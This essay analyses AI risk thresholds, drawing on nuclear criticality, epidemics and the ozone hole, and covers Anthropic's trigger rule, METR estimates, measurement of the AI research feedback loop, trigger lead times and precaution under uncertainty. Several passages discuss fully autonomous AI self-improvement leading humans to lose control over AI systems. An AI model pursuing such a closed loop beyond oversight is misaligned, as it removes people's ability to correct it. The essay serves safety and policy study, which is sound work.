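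A speed limit would forbid companies from exceeding the pace that now only sets off an alarm. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down, so the idea has some support among those it would restrict. Enforcing a limit would require a much better measure of pace than any now available. If the limit were twice the old pace, METR's range of 1.1 to 2.9 would put the same company anywhere from 55% to 145% of the limit. Improvements also spread between companies, so limiting one company would do little if its rivals were not limited too.

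Preparing for a shutdown is useful even if measurements stay poor, because it shortens the response lag. A government that first has to work out whom to call, which computers to turn off and which essential services depend on them could lose weeks after an alarm. Planning would save some of that time, though it wouldn't settle who has the authority to order a shutdown or what evidence would justify one.

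### The case against fixed triggers

Critics of fixed triggers can object that the danger is practically the same when AI multiplies the pace of progress by 1.97 as when it multiplies it by 2.03, though only the second triggers the rule. A precise line also encourages people to argue over hundredths when even the whole number is in doubt, and a company just under the line may feel free to carry on as before.

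If a trigger has burdensome consequences, the company has reason to report a smaller AI speedup. It can do this without lying by choosing a favourable baseline, running fewer tests or leaving a model's best performance undiscovered. Anthropic's trigger has fairly mild consequences, which weakens this temptation but also makes the trigger less useful.

Companies can also change the thresholds in their own rules. In 2026 Anthropic rewrote its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons, which had covered AI that could "significantly help" an attacker and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. According to The Next Web, Anthropic says its models may significantly help relevant attackers but do not meet the new definition. Anthropic also says the new wording fits the threat better, which may well be true, and a company that could never relax a rule would have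 a reason to write only weak ones. But when a company changes a threshold as its models approach the old one, outsiders can't easily tell whether it is correcting the rule or making an excuse to avoid it.

Mowshowitz expects companies to explain away a crossed trigger if it looks harmless, and to react to an obvious danger even if no trigger covers it. He would still like them to honour a trigger when they think it "should not count", because people in a hurry to release a product will always find a reason why this case is different. He doesn't rule out relaxing a rule on good evidence, but wants a much higher bar when a trigger is about to be crossed.

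*Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) offers a partial answer to the problem of false precision. It distinguishes limits on risk, such as a maximum increase in the chance that criminals use AI to cause a given amount of damage, from limits on what a model can do. Limits on risk are better founded because they directly address what people want to avoid, but nobody can yet estimate such risks reliably. The paper therefore recommends that companies decide how much risk is acceptable, use that to help set limits on ability, and base their decisions mainly on those limits. Companies can then use a rough estimate to help choose a trigger without relying on it alone to judge whether a model is safe.

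Applying this recommendation to Anthropic's rule would mean estimating how much acceleration society could cope with and setting the trigger accordingly. Anthropic explains what its trigger should catch, but doesn't derive the factor of two from an acceptable level of risk. The recommendation does less to address the incentive to underreport, since a company can understate the results of a capability test almost as easily as an estimate of risk. To address that incentive, someone outside the company has to set the limit or judge whether the company has reached it. Koessler and colleagues regard governments as the most legitimate bodies to decide how much risk is acceptable. Anthropic writes in its policy that third parties overseeing all the leading developers would probably be the best judges of whether a company's safety case is good enough.

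## What the cases share, and whether such risks deserve special attention

The three historical cases and the three AI cases have less in common than the usual comparison of AI with a nuclear pile suggests.

| Case | What grows | How fast | Threshold known beforehand? | What people could measure below it | Response lag | Reversible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear chain reactions | Neutrons | Doubling in a minute or two just past critical, in a second or less past prompt criticality | Yes, by calculation and counting | Neutron counts | A second or two by hand, less with automatic rods | The reaction is, radiation doses are not |
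| Epidemics | Infections | Every three days for Covid-19 in Britain | Roughly, once R₀ was measured | Share of people immune, size of outbreaks that died out | Weeks | The spread is, deaths are not |
| Ozone hole | Ozone loss | With the square of chlorine monoxide, over decades | No | Ozone, chlorine and temperature | About 15 years from discovery to the peak in chlorine | Yes, over about 80 years |
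| Sudden gains in AI ability | Length of task AI can complete | Doubling every 3.6 months | No | Accuracy on single steps | Unknown | Only if the developer can still withdraw the model |
| AI research feedback loop | Software efficiency | Roughly tripling each year, lately faster | In theory only | How much each gain adds to the next | Unknown, and measurement alone takes months | Companies can pause but can't unlearn better algorithms |
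| Anthropic's rule on doubled progress | Pace of progress | Roughly doubled since late 2025 | Anthropic chose the number | Test scores over time | 113 days before METR published its judgement | Anthropic can change the rule, not the progress already made |

The most important difference is how well people could locate the threshold. Fermi's team calculated it roughly from nuclear physics, then used neutron counts to determine which layer to stop at. Epidemiologists can't work out R₀ from a germ's biology, but they can measure it from how early cases spread and calculate the immunity threshold from it. AI researchers can't yet calculate or measure their threshold. In the published models, the research loop sustains itself above a factor of one, but Burtsev had to pick values for the main inputs because nobody has estimated them directly. In Burtsev's model, the loop also need not cross the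 threshold at any particular level of ability, so no test score can mark the crossing.

Anthropic's rule doesn't really belong in the column on thresholds. It is a trigger, and there is no evidence that anything changes when progress reaches exactly twice its old pace. The same is true of the limits on computing power in AI laws. When a US executive order required reports on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, Lawfare pointed out that this was more than anyone had yet used. The limit therefore separated future models from existing ones, regardless of which were dangerous.

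### The argument and how the cases bear on it

The argument for giving such risks special attention has four premises:

1. A safe record below a high threshold is poor evidence about what lies above it.
2. Growth past the threshold shortens the time left to act.
3. Institutions take a fairly fixed time to respond.
4. The harm may be too large or too lasting for people to learn from it.

If all four are true, people can't make the technology safe by trial and error, which is how they made most technologies safe.

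A safe record can be weak evidence that no threshold exists. Suppose there is an even chance that an activity has a threshold, and that the threshold, if it exists, is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 100 on some scale. If the activity reaches 10 without trouble, the chance that a threshold exists falls only from 50 to 47 percent. The chance of meeting it in the next ten units rises from 5 to 5.3 percent, because any threshold must now lie in the smaller range that remains.

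Tokaimura fits this premise, since six batches went into the tank without incident, and so does Guatemala, which had one measles case the year before its huge outbreak. The Chicago pile and the ozone record at Halley don't fit. By layer 25, neutron counts already indicated that the pile would go critical at a layer in the high forties, and the Halley data showed the ozone decline for about a decade before anyone published it. The right measurements can therefore be very good evidence even when a record of no harm is weak evidence. For AI, accuracy on single steps gives some warning of gains on long tasks, but nobody has an equally good measurement for the research loop.

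Whether growth leaves less time to act depends on how far past the threshold a system goes. It did with Covid-19 in March 2020, and it does in any reactor past prompt criticality. The ozone hole is a counterexample, because the damage built up over decades and governments had time to sign a treaty and then tighten it.

Burtsev's simulations suggest that AI progress could accelerate with or without an obvious take-off. Without any feedback, the simulated AI takes 24 years to reach roughly human level and another 72 to go far beyond it. In one scenario, the feedback loop rises slightly above the threshold, then drops back below it well before AI reaches human level. AI then reaches human level after 13 years instead of 24, with no obvious take-off. With much stronger feedback, the 72-year gap shrinks to less than half a year. Even a loop that never crosses the threshold brings far-superhuman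 AI forward by 22 years. The simulations are illustrations rather than forecasts, but they are a reason not to treat the threshold as the only thing that matters.

The premise that institutions respond slowly is true mainly of those that haven't prepared. Reactors have automatic safety rods, and the Montreal Protocol has a fast voting rule for tightening cuts in ozone-depleting chemicals. Britain had no similar arrangement for Covid in spring 2020.

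Two critics of drastic AI rules, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, provide some of the best evidence that governments are slow to act on AI. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), they write that decades of added veto points and procedure have made it hard for the US government to act. When they wrote it, they had not yet seen concrete federal action even on measures that both sides of the AI debate support, such as transparency requirements and legal protection for safety researchers.

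None of the historical cases fits the premise that the harm may be too great to learn from. Nuclear plants became much safer after their early accidents, and Britain held an inquiry into its Covid-19 response. The ozone hole will last for most of a century, but it was mild enough for people to correct the cause. This is partly a selection effect, since a catastrophe that nobody survived could not appear in a table of historical cases. The premise therefore has to rest on arguments about AI itself. Anthropic writes that full self-improvement might increase the risk of humans losing control over AI systems. Losing control would be unusually hard to learn from, because people could no longer correct the mistake.

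No past case satisfies all four premises, though Covid-19 comes close. Someone who is 70 percent sure that each premise is true of AI, and thinks the premises are independent, should be only 24 percent sure that all four are true. That is far from proof, but it is ample reason to look harder. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI already considers similar features when selecting systemic risks, including high velocity, compounding or cascading effects, and harm that is difficult or impossible to reverse (Chin, 2025, *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*).

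### Growth meets limits

Nothing grows exponentially for ever. *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth*, an essay from about 2023, argues that AI will run into limits on computing power, algorithms, training data, the speed of experiments and the predictability of the world. It concludes that AI will probably top out near the level of a very intelligent person who remembers everything humans know. Part of this argument has held up poorly. The essay predicted only small gains from training models on the rest of the world's text, but companies found other ways to improve them, and time horizons have kept growing exponentially.

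A commenter on the essay agreed that growth would flatten, but expected this to happen far above human level. Human neurons fire at most about a hundred times a second and the human brain has to fit through the birth canal, but neither limit applies to computers.

The disagreement is about where the ceiling is, and early growth gives almost no evidence of that. A common model of limited growth is dN/dt = (N/T)(1 − N/K), where K is the ceiling and T sets the early doubling time. Under this model, growing from a thousandth of the ceiling to a tenth of it takes only about 2 percent longer than it would with no ceiling. The limit therefore gives almost no protection if serious harm begins at a tenth of the ceiling, but complete protection if harm begins above it.

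Surges in Lady Godiva, the uranium sphere at Los Alamos, stopped on their own but could still have killed someone standing nearby. The half-year leap in Burtsev's fastest scenario also happens under a fixed ceiling.

Other writers expect friction to slow AI progress long before it reaches any final limit. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* (2026) argues that self-improvement is real but doesn't lead to a fast take-off, and Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026) points to the difficulty of getting many AI agents to work productively on one project. These objections are better than the general point about exponentials because they are testable.

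### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor have a different reason to doubt that AI has a dangerous threshold. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they separate inventing AI methods, building products and adopting those products, and each stage has its own limits on how fast it can go. For nearly 40 years after Edison's first power station, electricity did little for factory productivity, because owners first had to redesign their factories around production lines. In August 2024, 40 percent of US adults used generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5 percent of working hours. Adoption is slowest where mistakes can do serious harm, and for good reason. A widely sold tool for predicting sepsis did well in its maker's own tests, then missed two thirds of cases in hospitals.

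They therefore expect AI's economic effects to take decades, even if AI methods improve extremely fast. In AI as Normal Technology's *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), they also distinguish a system's capability (what it can do) from its power (what people allow it to do). They reject the idea of a critical point beyond which humans can't stay in control, because people still decide whether to let a system run a bank or a power grid, however capable it becomes.

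This argument is strong for jobs and economic growth but weaker for two other routes to harm, misuse and the research loop. Narayanan and Kapoor concede in their 2026 essay that an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. The research loop needs only a handful of AI companies to adopt it, and they have done so quickly. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cites Anthropic's claim that Claude had written 80 percent of the code the company merged.

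Their confidence that people will withhold power from AI also depends on competition not pushing companies to grant it. They argue that unsafe products fail in the market, and cite self-driving cars, where the most careful company, Waymo, is ahead and two less careful rivals have left the business. This may not hold for a model that a company uses only for its own research, since no customer sees it.

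A critical reply, *AI is not normal technology* (2026), accepts that the effects may well arrive gradually at first, but argues that this doesn't make AI a normal technology. Both sides expect a slow start, so seeing one can't settle the argument between them.

The two sides disagree less about the research loop than you would expect from their titles. Narayanan and Kapoor admit they could be wrong about self-improvement and want early warning systems for it. In a September 2026 note, Narayanan predicts no sudden change even when AI can do every task that people can specify, because humans will still have to do the vaguer work between those tasks. But he thinks a fully closed loop, in which humans do no part of the work, could cause humans to lose control, and that it is a better target for regulation than computing power.

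They also think that special attention to thresholds leads to the wrong kind of protection. They prefer resilience, the capacity to deal with harm wherever it comes from, built through measures such as finding software flaws before attackers do or screening orders for synthetic DNA. A major advantage of resilience is that it doesn't require knowing where a threshold lies. Its weakness is that some harm may be too large to absorb. Societies recover from cyberattacks, but a recovery plan is little use if people have lost the means to carry it out. The case for relying mainly on resilience therefore depends on how well unrecoverable harm can be ruled out.

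### Catastrophe by accumulation

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) sets out an "accumulative" view of how AI could cause an existential catastrophe, in opposition to the picture of one decisive event. On this view, smaller disruptions weaken economies, governments and public trust until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse. The paper illustrates this with an imagined 2040 that combines four disruptions, any one of which society could survive: fake evidence has ruined public debate, hijacked household devices attack power grids, surveillance has spread through democracies, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025.

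This changes where to look for a threshold, but doesn't remove it. Suppose ten new disruptions begin each year, each lasts a year, and each sets off k more before it ends. The number under way settles at 10/(1 − k), which is 20 if k is 0.5 and 100 if k is 0.9. Once k reaches one, the number keeps growing. The threshold therefore depends on how often one failure causes another and how quickly people repair the damage, not on how capable the best AI model is.

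There is little evidence for this route. The 2040 scenario is a thought experiment, and Kasirzadeh leaves open where the critical point would be. Narayanan and Kapoor think harms of this kind are extremely serious but unlikely to threaten human existence. Still, anyone who watches only the research loop could miss a collapse that began elsewhere.

Some catastrophes may not need feedback. Chin classes AI-assisted chemical and biological attacks as linear risks, because the path runs directly from a capable model to an attacker to mass injury. Superlinear growth and a high threshold are reasons to pay attention to a risk, but a risk without them may still deserve attention.

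### When a claimed threshold deserves attention

Giving these risks special attention can draw attention away from other problems. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) argues that more urgent AI harms should come first, especially when research money is short. Acting on a feared danger can also do damage. In the 1990s the US government restricted encryption software because criminals might use it, but it later had to relax the restrictions, and encryption went on to make online banking and shopping possible.

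One answer to Brookings is that a risk whose visible phase is shorter than the response lag won't look urgent until it is too late to respond. This is correct, but people could say the same about almost anything. For example, they could say that email may have done no great harm only because the world hasn't yet sent enough of it. No safe record could count against such a claim.

Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk speculative when nobody knows whether it is really zero and further research could settle the question. Their example is the asteroid YR4, which in early 2025 had about a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. It also shows that a speculative risk can deserve attention. Astronomers settled the question by taking more measurements, and they could do so because they knew how asteroids move and what to measure.

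A claimed threshold should meet similar conditions before it earns special attention:

- Someone has seen the mechanism at work, at least on a small scale. A self-reinforcing process is the best evidence, though a sharp physical change, such as the formation of clouds below a certain temperature, would also do.
- The claim names the quantity that matters, and explains why behaviour should change at a particular value.
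- Some measurement made below the threshold could show that the claim is wrong.
- There is a plausible path from the crossing to serious harm, faster than people could respond.

A useful test should also give people grounds to drop a worry. The worry that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere met the first two conditions, but once physicists had calculated that the burning couldn't sustain itself, they had good reason to turn to other problems.

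The ozone hole shows why the conditions shouldn't be applied too strictly. In 1974 Molina and Rowland had a mechanism and chemicals they could measure, but they couldn't have named the cloud temperature that turned out to matter. Anyone who insisted on an exact threshold would have dismissed them. A claim should be required to have a mechanism, but one that lacks only the exact threshold may still deserve research funding.

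AI research does fairly well on this test, because AI is already speeding up the work that produces better AI, and so part of the mechanism is visible. But *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) warns that more AI participation in research doesn't by itself demonstrate a sustained process. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) gives a stricter criterion. Each system must help produce a successor that can make the next improvement with less work, or a larger improvement with the same resources, and this must continue from one system to the next. One faster year at one company doesn't establish that this is happening. Salvaggio also points out that when METR published its estimate, Anthropic was about to sell shares at a hoped-for valuation of $1.4 trillion.

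The loop meets the condition of a named quantity, because economists and Burtsev independently arrived at a factor of one. But this factor is hard to measure. Cunningham and colleagues call tracking it arguably the most important empirical exercise in the field, yet they found no data on how much computing power companies use to run AI models for research. Even the simpler estimate of how much progress has sped up is unstable. According to *Over eight months of progress in two* (2026), Anthropic's own scores up to April implied growth 1.86 times as fast as before if the trend changed with Claude Opus 4.5, and 4.28 times as fast if it changed one model later.

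The path to harm is plausible but hasn't been demonstrated. In a passage that Narayanan quotes with approval, OpenAI writes that fully autonomous self-improvement "is not happening today" but could leave people unable to oversee research they no longer understand. A leading developer and a prominent sceptic both name this danger, so it deserves serious measurement, though their agreement doesn't show that the threshold is close.

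The claim that everything will change once a company builds artificial general intelligence (AGI) is much worse, because the term has more than 20 definitions and no specific quantity attached to it. In spring 2025, some prominent commentators thought OpenAI's o3 model was already AGI, while others saw only a marginal improvement, and no measurement could have settled who was right. AI as Normal Technology adds that a company might have AGI while still far from self-improvement, or the reverse. Helen Toner, who writes on AI policy, advises anyone predicting such a change to say which milestone will cause it and why. One milestone she suggests is fully automated AI research, which would replace the vague claim about AGI with the much better one about the research loop.

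## Monitoring and precaution when the threshold's position is unknown

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge described a dilemma in controlling new technologies. While a technology is young, it is easy to change, but nobody knows what harm it will do. By the time people know, they have built factories, jobs and habits around it, and changing it is slow and expensive.

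A high threshold makes the dilemma worse. Suppose every household that buys a certain device does a little damage. When a tenth of households own one, a tenth of the eventual damage is visible, and there are still few devices to replace. But if the damage begins only when 80 percent of households own one, there is no evidence of harm until there are many devices to replace.

Collingridge advised favouring technologies that stay easy to correct. That doesn't help if the first mistake can't be corrected. People then have to look for signs of the threshold before they reach it, or stop some distance short of where it might be.

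### Slower recovery as a warning

Some systems recover more slowly from small disturbances as they approach a tipping point, a pattern scientists call critical slowing down. Similarly, as a bowl is gradually flattened, a ball inside it takes longer to roll back to the middle after each nudge, and eventually it doesn't come back. In the simplest model, a fraction q of any disturbance remains after one day, and the tipping point is at q = 1. If small random disturbances keep arriving, the system's variance is 1/(1 − q²) times that of a single day's disturbances.

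| q | Days for a disturbance to shrink to a tenth | Variance compared with one day's disturbances |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.3 | 1.3 times |
| 0.9 | 22 | 5.3 times |
| 0.99 | 229 | 50 times |

An observer can watch for both changes without knowing where the threshold is. A chain reaction below its threshold behaves the same way, with k in place of q and generations in place of days.

In *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* (2011), Carpenter and colleagues tested the idea on a whole lake. Over three years, they gradually added predatory fish to a small lake in the northern United States until its food web reorganised, using a neighbouring lake for comparison. The warning signs appeared more than a year before the reorganisation was complete. The test was a success, but the researchers were causing the change themselves and knew which lake to watch.

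Elsewhere the method is less dependable, partly because of false alarms. Suppose 5 of 100 monitored lakes are close to a tipping point, and a test detects 80 percent of those but also goes off for 20 percent of the others. It will raise 23 alarms, 19 of them false.

Researchers often test early warning signals, such as slow recovery from disturbances, on records of systems that collapsed. This can make the signals look more reliable than they are. *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (Boettiger and Hastings, 2012) showed that a system that collapses purely by chance often drifts beforehand in a way that resembles slow recovery. A fair test would also include the many similar systems that didn't collapse.

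A large enough random shock can push a system past a threshold without warning, while the system is still recovering quickly from small shocks. Ditlevsen and Johnsen concluded in *Tipping Points: Early Warning and Wishful Thinking* (2010) that this probably explains the abrupt warmings recorded in ice-age Greenland ice. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, add that warnings tend to arrive late, when few responses are left.

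### Measuring the AI research loop below one

Fermi's team could plot inverse counts because a steady source of neutrons kept disturbing the pile. AI companies disturb their own research loop whenever they introduce a better model, so in principle they could measure how strongly it responds. Burtsev identifies the quantities they would need, and a company could estimate them roughly as follows:

- **How much a better model raises research productivity.** The company could give a new model to half its teams, chosen at random, a few weeks before the rest, and compare their results.
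- **How much of that gain reaches the next model.** This requires a record of each improvement, AI's part in it, and whether it survived testing and went into the next model.
- **How fast progress gets harder.** The company would track how much staff time and computing power each further gain takes. Burtsev measures gains by the falling cost of completing a fixed set of tasks to a fixed standard.
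- **How long a development cycle takes, and how much companies learn from each other.** The second of these needs data from several companies.

The multiplication factor is the product of the first two quantities divided by the third, so their errors compound. If the true factor is 0.8 and each of the three measurements could be 20 percent too high or too low, the estimate could be anywhere from 0.43 to 1.44.

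Critical slowing down is also much less convenient here than in a reactor. At a factor of 0.9, the effect of an extra improvement takes at least 22 cycles to fade to a tenth. In Fermi's pile that took seconds at most, but with six-month development cycles it would take 11 years. A company would therefore have to measure a single cycle carefully instead of waiting to see whether the effect dies out.

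The trend in the loop's strength should be easier to measure than its level. If a company made the same errors in each estimate, values of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 for three successive models would still show that the loop was getting stronger. For other possible AI thresholds, nobody has settled what to measure. Perrier recommends keeping the critical quantity well away from its threshold, but the candidates for that quantity range from training compute to the strength of attacks on a model's safeguards.

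### How early a trigger must be

Suppose a quantity doubles every d months and becomes dangerous at level D, and a response takes L months to work. If people start to respond when the quantity is at level X, it will reach X × 2^(L/d) before the response takes effect. To keep that at or below D, the trigger has to satisfy

X ≤ D/2^(L/d)

If the quantity doubles every 4 months and the response takes 12 months, the quantity doubles three times before the response stops it. The trigger can therefore be no higher than one eighth of the danger level. The table gives the highest safe trigger as a percentage of the danger level.

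| Doubling time | 3-month response | 6-month response | 12-month response | 24-month response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 71% | 50% | 25% | 6% |
| 4 months | 59% | 35% | 12.5% | 1.6% |
| 3 months | 50% | 25% | 6% | 0.4% |
| 2 months | 35% | 12.5% | 1.6% | 0.02% |

Response time includes the time it takes to notice the problem. METR took 113 days to judge Anthropic's July models, and AI time horizons now double about every 110 days. A delay that long by itself halves the highest level at which a trigger can safely be set.

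The rule fails if growth speeds up during the response. Suppose the response takes 12 months and is triggered at one eighth of the danger level. If the first doubling after the trigger takes 4 months and each later one takes 20 percent less time than the one before, the quantity reaches the danger level in 9.8 months instead of 12, and by month 12 it is more than twice that level. A trigger at one sixteenth would have been early enough, because the doubling from one sixteenth to one eighth took 5 months. One cautious approach is to use the shortest doubling time expected before the danger level, here about 2.6 months, which puts the trigger at roughly one twenty-sixth.

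Using the formula also requires a danger level, and nobody has a reliable one for AI. Suppose, for illustration, that a time horizon of 1,000 hours were dangerous. At the present pace, a response that takes 12 months would have to begin at a time horizon of about 100 hours, which the best public models would reach in about seven months. If the danger level might be as low as 200 hours, the response would have to begin at 20 hours, which the best models have already passed. Uncertainty about the danger level can therefore mean that policymakers have to decide now whether to act.

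### Why groups fail to stop short

Stopping early is harder when several parties have to do it together. *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) tested this with 400 students in Germany, divided into 40 groups of ten. Each student could buy up to 10 chips at €0.10 each and another 10 at €1 each. Every chip bought paid €0.05 to each member of the buyer's group. If a group bought too few chips, everyone in it lost €15. Before buying, the students proposed a group target and pledged a personal contribution, but neither was binding.

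In half of the groups, students knew that they needed 150 chips, and 18 of these 20 groups avoided the loss. Uncertainty about the size of the loss made no significant difference. The other 20 groups knew only that the threshold was somewhere between 100 and 200 chips, with every value equally likely. They proposed higher targets, about 167 chips on average, but bought only about 79. Sixteen of them were certain to suffer the loss. The other four had at least an 80 percent chance of suffering it, and all four did.

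The reason is that when the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, an additional expensive chip costs a student more than it returns. Each chip within that range lowers the risk by one percentage point. Including the €0.05 payment, that is worth €2 to the group but only €0.20 to the student who pays €1 for the chip. When the threshold is known and everyone else has bought their share, holding back costs a student €15.

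This arithmetic predicts that cooperation should collapse once the range is wider than about 16 chips, and Barrett and Dannenberg tested the prediction with another 500 students. When the threshold was between 145 and 155, four of ten groups eliminated their risk, and the other six had at least a 30 percent chance of avoiding the loss. When it was between 140 and 160, every group suffered the loss. Scientists could therefore halve their uncertainty about a threshold without changing anyone's behaviour, if the range is still too wide.

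A warning that narrows down the threshold's position can help, but not reliably. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) had groups of six play ten rounds, at first knowing only that the threshold was between $0 and $240. Halfway through, some groups learned that it was within 10 percent of $120. Those groups then contributed significantly more, and 7 of 10 reached $120, compared with 3 of 10 that got no warning. With so few groups, that difference in success could be chance. Only two of the warned groups contributed the $132 needed to be completely safe. A vaguer warning, to within 30 percent, had no clear effect.

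The players in these experiments were students playing for a few euros, whereas governments can punish one another and negotiate for years. Real negotiators may also know less about the threshold than the range it lies in. In *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game*, groups did particularly badly when they didn't know how likely each possible threshold was. Those odds are also unknown for AI. Barrett and Dannenberg recommend agreements that don't depend on fear of the threshold, such as the Montreal Protocol, whose trade restrictions gave each country its own reason to join.

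### How fast to approach an unknown threshold

Even a decision-maker with no rivals has to choose how far to go when the threshold's position is unknown. *Tipping Points and Ambiguity in the Economics of Climate Change* (Lemoine and Traeger, 2012) models a planner who sets a carbon tax without knowing the temperature at which the climate will change irreversibly. In the main version, the threshold is equally likely to be at any temperature between the highest reached so far and 4.27°C. The planner learns that temperatures the world has already reached are safe.

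As the range that could still contain the threshold shrinks, each further step of the same size is more likely to cross it. If the world has warmed by 1°C without crossing the threshold, another 0.1°C has a 3 percent chance of crossing it (0.1/3.27). If the world has warmed by 3°C without crossing it, the chance is 8 percent (0.1/1.27).

The best policy in the model reduces emissions without ending them immediately. Accounting for the strongest tipping points raises the best carbon tax for 2015 from about $10 per tonne of carbon dioxide to between $13.50 and $14, and lowers peak warming under the best policy from 3.3°C to as little as 2.8°C. The published version, *Watch Your Step* (Lemoine and Traeger, 2014), reports that this tax increase grows over time. These numbers depend heavily on the model's assumptions about climate damage, but the effect of the delay between emissions and warming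 is more general. If temperature responded to emissions immediately, the planner would hold it for decades at the highest level known to be safe. Because temperature lags behind emissions, the planner can't control it that precisely and has to start cutting emissions earlier.

In Lemoine and Traeger's model, the planner learns immediately whether a step was safe. Liski and Salanié (2026), in *Catastrophes, delays, and learning*, instead assume that crossing the threshold triggers a catastrophe that arrives only after an unpredictable delay, so one may already be on its way. Suppose a step had a 10 percent chance of triggering a catastrophe, and half of all triggered catastrophes arrive within five years. After five quiet years, the chance that one is still coming is about 5 percent. There is therefore less evidence that a level is safe if people reached it recently and quickly than if they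 reached it long ago.

The planner's best response depends on whether cutting back would reduce the damage. If it would, the planner should cut back sharply when a pending catastrophe becomes more likely, then cautiously resume as years pass without one. If cutting back would do little, the best choice in the model is to enjoy the benefits while they last. That is logical for a planner who is nearly sure of disaster, but anyone who wanted to carry on regardless could also use it as an excuse.

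Safety regulators start from the risk they are willing to accept. Koessler and colleagues cite the British nuclear industry, where it is unacceptable for a member of the public to face a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000. If a threshold were equally likely to be anywhere in the next 100 units, that limit would allow a step of only 0.01 units a year. When so little is known about a threshold, a strict limit on risk is almost a ban, so research that narrows the range can be very valuable.

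### Weitzman's argument about extremes

The economist Martin Weitzman argued in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009) that the worst outcomes can dominate the calculation, however unlikely they are. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance of losing at least $1 trillion, a 1 percent chance of losing at least $10 trillion, and so on, with the chance falling tenfold each time the loss grows tenfold. Each tenfold range of losses, such as $1 trillion to $10 trillion, then adds about $230 billion to the average loss. If the pattern never ends, the average is infinite. If the chance fell a hundredfold at each step instead, each range would add less than the one before, and the average would be finite.

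Weitzman thought the dangerous pattern known as a fat tail arises naturally when people estimate a risk from limited data. People can learn little about unseen extremes from any amount of ordinary experience. The problem gets worse if each lost dollar hurts more as people approach destitution. A society that took the result literally would pay almost anything to reduce such a risk slightly.

William Nordhaus replied in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011) that this result holds only in special cases, where the tail is fat enough and the harm to people grows without limit as their consumption approaches zero. If even the end of civilisation counts as a finite loss, the infinity disappears, although the answer may then depend on how large a loss one assumes. The argument would also apply to asteroids, engineered viruses and many other dangers that could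 have fat tails, and nobody can spend almost everything on each of them. Weitzman's argument is therefore a good reason to study the worst cases, but not a reliable way to decide how much to spend on preventing them.

### Mirror bacteria

Scientists are trying to stop work toward mirror bacteria long before it becomes dangerous. Many biological molecules could exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right hand. Natural life almost always builds proteins from left-handed amino acids and uses right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would reverse both. Nobody has made one, and evolution can't produce one from existing life.

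The immune systems, viruses and predators that keep bacteria in check evolved to recognise the natural forms of biological molecules, so they might not stop a mirror bacterium. WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) warns of possible catastrophic harm to people, animals, plants and ecosystems. Only a few existing antibiotics would probably work, and protecting every affected species would probably be impossible. If the response never works, L in the lead-time rule is infinite and the highest safe trigger is zero.

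In December 2024, 38 scientists from nine countries warned in *Science* that nobody should create mirror organisms, even with built-in containment, unless compelling evidence emerges that such organisms would not be extraordinarily dangerous. Two of the signatories said in The Scientist's *Mirror Bacteria Research Poses Significant Risks, Dozens of Scientists Warn* that they are otherwise passionate defenders of scientific freedom. At a Paris conference in June 2025, the chair of the Institut Pasteur's ethics committee also said that research to create mirror life should not go ahead.

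It is harder to decide how far short of a mirror cell research should stop. Some scientists would stop before building a mirror ribosome, a mirror-image version of the cell's machine for building proteins, because it would bring a whole mirror cell much closer. Others worry about losing useful research. Participants at a US National Academies workshop heard that mirror molecules offer significant benefits and few risks. Drugs made from them can last longer, for example, because the body's enzymes don't easily break them down. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, concluded that more discussion is needed about which enabling technologies to control and how.

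The limits on mirror-life research were still unsettled in 2026. The WHO estimated that the ability to create mirror life was at least a decade away. According to ECOticias, two funders, the Sloan Foundation and Renaissance Philanthropy, have refused to pay for work aimed at creating mirror organisms, and the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers called in March for a global forum to agree on the red lines. *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) finds almost universal agreement against creating it but says prevention is proving harder than expected. *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity* (Nield, 2026) reports a possible way to detect it. Detection would help enforce a ban but would do much less good after a release.

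*A New Social Compact to Grapple with 'Mirror Life'* describes a US workshop where many of the 125 participants were unsure how risky mirror life would be, and notes that some people see it as an attractive platform for manufacturing or medicine. But WHO points out that chemical synthesis could probably supply enough mirror molecules for medicine without any mirror bacteria, so stopping short of creating the bacteria would sacrifice little. AI is a much harder case because the models built on the way to any threshold are themselves the useful products.

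### What a safety margin costs

People die while a technology that would have saved them is delayed. Suppose an AI system would prevent a million deaths a year. Delaying it for a year to reduce the chance of a catastrophe that kills all 8 billion people would, on average, save more lives than it lost only if it lowered that chance by more than 1 in 8,000. That is a small reduction for anyone who takes the catastrophe seriously, and counting future generations would make the required reduction even smaller. But a delay may not reduce the risk if only one company pauses.

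A regulator can make precaution less burdensome by leaving people free below the limit. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), a theoretical paper, studies a regulator who doesn't know what a developer will learn about a new technology. In its model, the safest policy is to leave research untaxed up to a hard limit and to move that limit as the regulator learns more. A tax that only discourages research can fail badly, because developers may become slightly more optimistic at each step and keep going. A hard limit prevents this, as long as the regulator can measure how far developers have gone.

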